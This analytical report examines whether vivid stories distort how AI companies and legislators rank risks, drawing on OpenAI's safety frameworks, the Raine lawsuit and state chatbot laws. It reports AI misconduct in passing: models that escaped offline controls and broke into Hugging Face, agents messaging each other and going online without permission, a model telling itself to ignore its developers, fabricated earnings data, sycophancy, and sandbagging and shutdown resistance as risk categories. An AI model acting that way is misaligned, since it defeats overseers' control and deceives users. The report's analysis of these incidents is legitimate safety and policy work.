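Some people skip the forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, point out that a flaw in one company's model often affects a dozen others, and that reporting it to every affected company could take a day or more. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, end up on social media instead.

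Publicity can be a good reason to act sooner. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public to rank it, but only two of the 12 systems collect that information. Once a jailbreak is public, attackers can copy it, which raises the yearly harm in the benchmark formula. Publicity also embarrasses the company, but embarrassment doesn't change the score. If a company always fixed public flaws first, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was trying to limit harm or embarrassment. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so outsiders can't check how companies treated flaws that stayed private.

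FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, accepts reports of hazards that haven't hurt anyone as well as incidents that have. The person filing a report first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Those answers determine which questions come next, and whoever receives the report does the ranking.

Companies can also look for problems without waiting for complaints. Researchers at OpenAI have AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then consider whether the chatbot's behaviour might have caused it. The models group similar cases to show common themes. This can reveal a problem that appears in many conversations, even if no single case would make a good story. The method covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations this way,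 and it could easily miss harms that people enjoy at the time.

### Severity, escalation and staff

OpenAI says its internal plan for responding to safety incidents contains procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The public description doesn't give the severity levels or explain how staff choose between them.

That missing detail matters because, if the vaccine experiments are a guide, a story should sway reviewers less when they estimate probability separately than when they pick "high" or "low". OpenAI does describe how it decides whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The decision draws on test results and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets people consider evidence that a score leaves out, but it could also give a memorable incident more influence.

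Another OpenAI practice favours abstract findings. When the company can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI applied the same caution to finding B, the abstract test result from the earlier example, it would act as though B were certainly real. B's score would then be 40, and no plausible exaggeration of finding A, the named victim's case, would raise A's score above that.

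Someone with authority also has to hear about the finding. In September 2026 OpenAI set up a process for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developers didn't intend. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready to disclose. A case that needs a minor investigation gets 12 business days, and a complex one, usually involving another organisation, takes longer. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

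This process determines what OpenAI tells the public, which may differ from what it fixes first. It doesn't obviously favor dramatic findings, since a case that hurt an outside company would probably go on the slowest track. A vivid story might help more in an appeal, where an employee has to convince busy executives who may be thinking about the press.

The six cases that OpenAI published with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had no named victims. In one, a model searched public code for exposed passwords and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. OpenAI was therefore willing to publicise some fairly abstract findings, but the timing followed news coverage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing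 AI Alignment* reports that OpenAI promised a disclosure standard after journalists had revealed more misbehaviour by its AI agents.

How companies assign staff is the hardest step to see from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the team that assesses catastrophic risks still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. If outsiders can't settle that, they have little chance of finding out how many hours anyone spent on a particular finding. But a vivid story could do the most damage at this step, because staff who move to one problem have to leave another.

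### Priorities set before any finding arrives

Companies also decide in advance which kinds of risk deserve special attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest procedures for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI adds a risk to its "Tracked Categories" if the risk meets five criteria.

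| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how advanced AI would lead to the severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can measure the AI capabilities that closely track the potential for harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would cause severe harm |
| Net new | People couldn't cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right |

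Three categories met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests new models for these capabilities and defines two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

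OpenAI also has "Research Categories" for risks that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. These include models deliberately underperforming on tests, and models copying themselves and resisting shutdown. OpenAI studies how these risks could lead to harm and tries to develop better tests for them, so a risk that fails a criterion now could become a tracked category later.

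None of the criteria requires that anyone has already been hurt. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Someone relying on the availability heuristic would instead neglect a danger with no past examples. AI that speeds up AI research would be especially easy to neglect, because it has no victim to name and few people could picture the harm.

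Other companies have similar priorities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies commonly set thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks and require new protections. The comparison includes an earlier version (2.2) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

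Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also about severe risks from advanced models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, divides these risks into misuse, such as for cyberattacks or weapons, and risks from misaligned models or AI that does AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, which should help it notice less extreme risks earlier.

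These companies probably wouldn't put catastrophes first in their most formal safety documents if vivid consumer harms dominated their thinking. But most of a company's staff could still spend their time on complaints. OpenAI says it set a high bar for the risks its policy covers so that the worst ones would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many less severe harms. That could mean the company was worried that everyday problems would otherwise draw attention away from the worst risks.

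The framework also wouldn't determine whether finding A or finding B comes first. A's 40 injuries a year are far too few to count as severe harm. B's 2,000 might be enough if the injuries were grave. But B would probably fail other criteria, because bad advice was available long before AI and the company could correct the model. OpenAI would have to rank both findings through its ordinary processes, which it doesn't describe in enough detail to predict the order.

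### How slow harms miss the list

Suppose that relying on chatbots gradually makes people worse at checking whether something is true. This hypothetical systemic risk could have enormous effects if hundreds of millions of people were affected, and someone could describe a plausible way for it to happen. But it might not count as measurable, because tests before a model's release couldn't easily show how years of use would affect people. It also wouldn't be instantaneous, and OpenAI could argue that schools or better products would have time to fix it.

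The written criteria would keep this risk off the list even if no story competed with it. If OpenAI had acted on a chatbot injury but not on this risk, the criteria would be enough to explain the inaction, without appealing to the injury's vividness.

There are reasonable arguments for both criteria. A company that plans to hold back a model at a certain danger level needs some way to tell when it has reached that level. A slow harm also gives people time to notice and respond, which a released virus doesn't. But time only helps if someone is watching, and slow harms can also become irreversible. An irreversible harm can qualify under the criteria, but irreversibility may be very hard to prove years in advance.

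The handling of persuasion risks shows how much depends on these definitions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle them outside the framework, through measures such as limiting political uses of its products and investigating misuse. OpenAI's document on legal compliance covers a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", probably because European rules call for it. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation in its main framework.

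That compliance document also uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than this report does. Its examples are single incidents on about the scale set by California's SB 53. That threshold is much lower than the "severe harm" threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but a harm that never produces a single incident could still be hard to classify as a systemic risk.

### The model that flattered its users

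In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it far too flattering and agreeable. AI researchers call this sycophancy. The company then published a review of how it had missed the problem.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But according to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of their pre-release tests checked for it.

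OpenAI released the update anyway. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the release was premature. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers' impressions, which he calls "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025).

This is nearly the reverse of a vivid story distorting triage. The testers' unease was a qualitative warning but not a story, since it didn't describe a particular user who had come to harm. OpenAI gave it too little weight. Companies that rely heavily on tests may sometimes need to worry more about ignoring impressions than about giving them too much weight.

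OpenAI also had good results on other behaviour but no results for sycophancy, so the lack of a bad result shouldn't have reassured anyone much. The A/B tests could even have made things worse by giving a flattering model high scores, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

People remember this warning from OpenAI's testers because it turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI should have trusted them. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers felt uneasy about a model that was fine. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, or 17%, would then be right. Stopping every update that made testers uneasy would delay a lot of good ones. But a 17% chance of a serious fault is more than three times the usual 5%, which would easily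 justify taking a few days to test for whatever was bothering them.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI responded with some of the most expensive safety measures it has described publicly. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

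OpenAI also announced that it would change the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, both call this a rewrite. Most of the changes OpenAI described apply while a model is still in development. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it wants stronger evidence throughout training that they behave as intended.

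These changes didn't replace the five criteria. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework to rate a new model on September 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework for such practices. The announced changes all concern monitoring, alignment and security, so they wouldn't obviously help a slow social harm get onto the list.

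The breach looks at first like a good example of a vivid incident setting priorities. It had an identifiable victim, it made headlines, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The company had also missed earlier signs that involved no victim.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was leaving messages for other agents and getting online without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled a related security problem in July |
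| July | Models had broken into Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| Early August | Tests couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security standards |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The company promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Leaders who didn't understand the May finding couldn't have ranked it, so the failure happened before triage. A more dramatic report might have reached more senior people, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the report's plainness was the problem.

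The breach was also important new evidence. In May, staff knew that an agent had got online. By late July, they knew that models could find unknown security flaws, work together and break into another company. A careful reviewer would have raised their estimates of both the probability and the likely harm of a future incident, even after reading only a dry summary. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring addresses that mistake. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the incident, it found they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

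The best evidence against the vividness explanation is the case of Astra, which had nothing to do with the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused some work on the model because of test results and expert assessments, although nobody had been hurt. The framework had defined the "Critical" threshold more than a year earlier, and OpenAI announced its decision the day after concluding that it couldn't rule that level out. Axios also reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

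But the Astra results arrived 17 days after OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the breach. Staff were already on alert, and ignoring another warning would have looked terrible. The same results might have met a slower response in June. Still, OpenAI doesn't always need an incident before it acts. In June 2025, with no comparable breach just before, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. It didn't announce a pause then, but "High" is the lower threshold, so the comparison can't show how much the breach affected its response in 2026.

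A fairer comparison would be a near miss in which the models found the same security flaws and could have entered another company's systems, but didn't. OpenAI would have had much of the same evidence, without a victim or news coverage. If it would still have paused training, vividness isn't needed to explain the pause.

On the public record, new evidence explains more of what OpenAI did than vividness does, because the measures match weaknesses that the breach exposed and the Astra pause followed a threshold set in advance. Publicity may still have affected how quickly the company moved and how much it was willing to spend. Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. If they are right, some of the fixes were cheap enough to deserve high priority well before July.

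## Do governments act on chatbot deaths before systemic risks?

The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI new evidence. The death of Adam Raine is a stricter test of a story's effect, because OpenAI may already have had most of the evidence when his parents went public.

### From a death to a Senate hearing

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

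The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations had become but never ended them (Fortune, 2025). They also say OpenAI had technology that it used against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use for self-harm.

OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which the company said its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer and promised parental controls. A week later, it previewed 120 days of changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), including sending conversations that showed acute distress to a model that follows safety rules more consistently.

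LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its chatbot's safety, citing a recent suicide in California. In September 2025, Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee what it was like to read his son Adam's conversations with the chatbot. Find Way's *Parents of deceased teen Adam Raine urge Senate to act* (2025) quotes him as saying that the chatbot had "groomed" his son.

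The lawsuit clearly affected when OpenAI spoke. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but was doing so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It's less clear that the lawsuit changed what engineers worked on, since some of the work had started before it. OpenAI said it had learned about the weakness in long conversations "over time", and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had already cut poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

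OpenAI announced the parental controls and the 120-day plan only after the lawsuit. If it already knew about the weakness, the lawsuit may have made the problem a higher priority mostly by adding publicity and the prospect of a jury trial. But engineers may not have read Raine's conversations until August, and if so, the lawsuit also gave them new evidence. OpenAI later built a system that carries warning signs from one conversation into the next, a fix that a detailed case history might suggest.

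### What 1.2 million people a week can show

Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The statistic attracted almost as much attention as the story. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number of such users at around 1.2 million.

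This is a count of people who may be in danger, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them were probably suicidal before they opened the app. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, or roughly one person in 6,800, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. At that rate, about 117,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The figure for ChatGPT's users could be quite different, since many live in other countries and they may be younger than average. But some deaths are certain to follow chatbot conversations by coincidence.

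Small errors could also change the estimate a lot. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, and OpenAI didn't correct for that, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who hide their intentions or express them indirectly.

To estimate harm, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly and how often a bad reply made things worse. OpenAI said the rate of replies falling short of its standards had dropped by about 65%, but didn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after the drop. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time and the previous version 77%, but OpenAI warns that such results don't represent typical conversations. Experts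 also disagree about what a good reply is, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The number still matters for triage because it shows how many people a failure could reach. If 1% of those 1.2 million people received a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. A reviewer who had never heard of Adam Raine would have good reason to put this problem near the top of the list.

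OpenAI also worked on harms that are less likely to produce a lawsuit. It estimated that another 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it had cut poor replies in that area by about 80%. The company's response came after the news coverage but went well beyond the kind of case that had been reported.

### Counting laws, and reading them

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and six states had enacted such laws in 2026 by the time Pluribus News published *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*.

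Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are much rarer. In 2025, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, refers to three such state laws in total. Congress hasn't passed any. As of 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals, one of which was still a discussion draft.

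| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California (chatbots) | Law since 2025 | Tell users they are talking to a machine; follow a protocol for preventing harm; give minors extra protection. Users can sue for damages |
| S 9051, New York (chatbots) | Passed the legislature in June 2026 | Don't offer companion chatbots to under-18s; fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| SB 53, California, and the RAISE Act, New York (frontier) | Law since 2025 | Publish how the company assesses and reduces severe risks and secures its models; report serious incidents |
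| FRONTIER Act, revised (frontier) | Bill in Congress | Have independent organisations evaluate models. A regulator could block dangerous ones, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (frontier) | Bill in Congress | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (frontier) | Discussion draft in Congress | Accept government evaluators inside the company, meet government safety standards and, if told to, limit how fast capabilities grow |

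The three federal proposals would do far more than any law in the table. The power to block a model goes much further than the power to fine a company for leaving out a warning. Comparing the chatbot laws that passed with the frontier bills that stalled is therefore partly a comparison of mild measures with strong ones, which are harder to pass on any subject. The frontier laws that did pass are also mild. After the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, states moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

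The number of chatbot laws may also overstate their effect. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that the industry played a large part in drafting many of the state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. According to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, several near-identical bills leave out web applications, which could exempt Meta and Google. Only the state attorney general can enforce the strictest of these bills, so a family like the Raines couldn't sue under them.

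Another problem with the count is that even legislators who cared equally about both kinds of risk would probably write more chatbot laws. When a company publishes a safety document to comply with California's law, people everywhere can read it, so a tenth state gains little by demanding the same document. A chatbot rule may protect only the residents of the state that passed it, which gives every state a reason to pass its own.

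### Which came first?

Governments took up frontier risks before most people had heard of a chatbot death. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 governments held an AI Safety Summit and the European Union reworked its AI Act to cover generative models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 by then, and a chatbot death was not the reason.

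In California, Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243, a chatbot law, on 13 October. The same day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill, even though Matthew Raine had testified only a month earlier. LexisNexis had reported that tech groups preferred SB 243.

Raine's case can't have started any of this legislation, because the bills came first. By July 2025 Carnegie Endowment was already comparing SB 53 with the RAISE Act, and *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* described state chatbot bills that spring. The lawsuit may have helped SB 243 pass. Earlier stories, such as Setzer's death in 2024, may have prompted the bill.

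In Congress, children's safety has moved further. The House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, after removing a duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By contrast, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

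Congress took up frontier risk while it was still working on chatbots. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Senator Adam Schiff is a lead sponsor of both the MONITOR Act and a chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Legislators in at least four states have combined child safety and frontier risk in one bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. Concern for children may have helped the frontier measures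 advance in those states.

### Why else might chatbots get more laws?

Legislators may have better evidence about chatbots than about systemic risks, because chat logs record exactly what the product wrote and no similar record exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But the logs aren't enough to establish whether a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did, which is compatible with OpenAI's account.

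The news coverage is even less conclusive. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with usable information on sources, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one cited police or medical records. Yet 51 of 60 articles included calls for regulation. Legislators who followed this coverage learned a lot about how some chatbots had behaved but little about how many deaths chatbots had caused.

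Liability law also favours harms with victims. A bereaved family can sue under rules much older than AI, while nobody can sue over a disaster that may never happen. NPR found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*), and eight more states followed on 14 October. Those eight states shared lawyers, their complaints had long identical passages, and many of their claims echoed earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Officials with a tested legal argument and a recent settlement to cite would have reason to sue even if no single story had moved them.

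Politicians from both parties can support protecting children. New York's legislature voted unanimously for S 9051, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Addressing frontier risk also has some bipartisan support. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original bill. But Obernolte no longer formally supports the bill in its revised form, and Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, reports little agreement in Congress about what to do.

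Chatbot harms may also be easier to remedy. A legislator can copy SB 243, and a company can add a warning or a parental control without changing how it trains its models. But an easy remedy justifies a higher priority only if it works. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, argues that age checks for everyone and blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them well.

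Lobbying could have widened the gap. Companies that expect some regulation have an incentive to push for rules they find acceptable, which fits their preference for SB 243 and the exemptions in later bills. They were also trying to stop state regulation altogether, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A federal draft in June 2026 would have kept companion-chatbot laws in place but might have overridden the three state frontier laws. Campaigners also write bills, and Public Citizen says it has drafted five model laws on AI. Lobbying explains what the chatbot laws contain better than it explains why legislators wanted them.

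The simplest explanation for governments acting on chatbot deaths first is that people are already being hurt. Legislators may put present injuries ahead of future ones because the future ones might never happen. That is a good reason to act on chatbots soon, but not to delay action on frontier models if a disaster would be irreversible, since the best time to prevent one is before anyone has been hurt.

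Some of these explanations overlap with vividness, because a story can persuade both parties to agree, bring in lawyers and make a remedy look urgent. Even if party agreement fully accounted for the number of chatbot laws, a story could have produced that agreement. The experiments on state legislators give some reason to doubt that stories have this effect, since a family's story failed to win them over, but those legislators read it privately, with no voters watching.

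### Moral panic or overdue response?

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* argues that grief and fear distorted the evidence in past panics about technology and could do so again in Garcia's case. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* complains that coverage reduces suicide to a single cause and overlooks warning signs that came before the chatbot. It also cites a study in which over 90% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health support found them helpful. If that support prevents some deaths, a law that makes chatbots refuse to discuss suicide could lead to others. Nobody could identify those victims, so no parent could testify that a chatbot would have saved their child.

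The share of American 12- to 17-year-olds with serious suicidal thoughts fell from nearly 13% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, while chatbots were spreading, according to a government survey reported in Plugged In's *On the Radar*. This is weak evidence that chatbots are safe, because other causes could have outweighed any increase from chatbots, and the survey ended before Raine's death.

People who think the response is justified can cite evidence besides the deaths. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. These are self-reports, and a teenager and a clinician might disagree about what counts as encouragement. But controlled tests have also found unsafe responses. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes one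 study of 9,000 standardised responses in which commercial chatbots sometimes gave dangerous information, and another in which they failed to direct people to crisis services properly.

The second group is more convincing on whether to act at all, because the tests show a defect in the product and OpenAI has admitted to one. Even Ambrose, who warns against moral panic, accepts that recent deaths and violence establish "a clear need" for effective rules. The critics have the better case on which rules to choose. A ban passed unanimously a few months after a run of terrible stories could easily be the wrong rule, even when the danger is real.

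None of this shows whether frontier risks should have come first. Critics and supporters of chatbot laws mostly argue about how serious chatbot harms are, but showing that vivid stories distorted priorities would require comparing those harms with whatever legislators neglected.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could compare states that have similar politics, laws and chatbot use, only some of which had a widely reported local death. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya asked legislators for a law after her 13-year-old daughter Juliana, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died. If states where a family did this acted sooner than the others, that would suggest that stories matter. The evidence would be stronger if the effect were weaker for deaths that became public during a busy news week, as it was for disaster relief during the Olympics. There are probably too few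 cases to do this yet.

Comparing chatbot harms would also help test whether vividness affects which ones governments address. OpenAI estimates that suicidal planning and emotional attachment each affect 0.15% of weekly users. Suicidal planning is more serious, so it should come first. But if attachment was still neglected even where it was cheap to address and had support from both parties, vividness would be a better explanation. NPR reports that the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died in October 2025, has sued Google, yet most of the new laws concentrate on children. If vividness alone drove legislation, an adult's death would be nearly as effective in prompting it. Legislators may think that children need more protection, which is defensible, or they may find it easier to sympathize with them.

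Even after a frontier AI disaster, it would be hard to tell whether vivid stories drive legislation. If a disaster killed dozens of people and Congress passed the SAFE AI Act a month later, Congress might have acted because of the victims' stories, the proof that such disasters can happen, the lawsuits or the sudden agreement between the parties.

The best evidence about OpenAI could come from the Raine lawsuit, because a court can make a company hand over internal records. These might show when staff first reported that safeguards weakened in long conversations, how they rated the problem and what they worked on instead. If they rated it low in July 2025 and high in September, their written reasons for the change would show whether they had learned more about the danger or were reacting to the lawsuit.

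## Can stories also inflate abstract risks?

Novelists, campaigners and researchers have all described AI catastrophes as a chain of events with characters and dates, even though systemic risks have no victim to name. If these stories make systemic risks seem likelier than the evidence supports, they could also move those risks up the list of priorities.

### Adding detail to a forecast

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists behind the availability heuristic, questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both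 events.

Those averages can't both be right, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. Mentioning the invasion seems to have raised the estimates by giving the superpowers a reason for the suspension.

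People may make this mistake because they average probabilities when they should multiply them, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a paper on probability judgements. Suppose someone thinks an outcome has a 10% chance and then hears about an earlier step with a 70% chance. Averaging them gives 40%, but the chance that both happen can't be more than 10%.

The gap grows as the story gets longer. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who averaged the steps would estimate 70%.

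Some researchers doubt that people are reasoning badly. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists other explanations, including that people misunderstand the wording. The form of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number out of 100 men instead, only 25% did. Thinking about individual cases seems to help, but there are no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

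A reviewer could also overcorrect, because the 17% is only the chance of that particular scenario, and the disaster could happen in other ways. If a different disaster could happen in 20 unrelated ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. That is slightly higher than for the five-step scenario, but 20 unlikely possibilities are hard to turn into a good story. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a single chain of events over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways.

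These errors matter more for systemic risks than for most consumer harms, because a systemic risk's score is often a very small probability multiplied by a very large harm. If a disaster would injure a million people, a probability of 0.14% implies 1,400 expected injuries and 0.47% implies 4,700. A reader might barely notice the difference between the two probabilities, but it more than triples the score.

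### Dramatic catastrophes and dull ones

Films and novels may have a similar effect. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good entertainment because those futures feel familiar. He calls this "good-story bias". Many films show heroes fighting off robots, but few show humanity dying out without warning, which Bostrom thinks may be much more probable.

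Bostrom suggests this possibility but doesn't test it. He doesn't conclude that people worry too much about extinction. Correcting for the bias would mean taking dull disasters more seriously and exciting ones less seriously, and he thinks this could increase overall concern about extinction.

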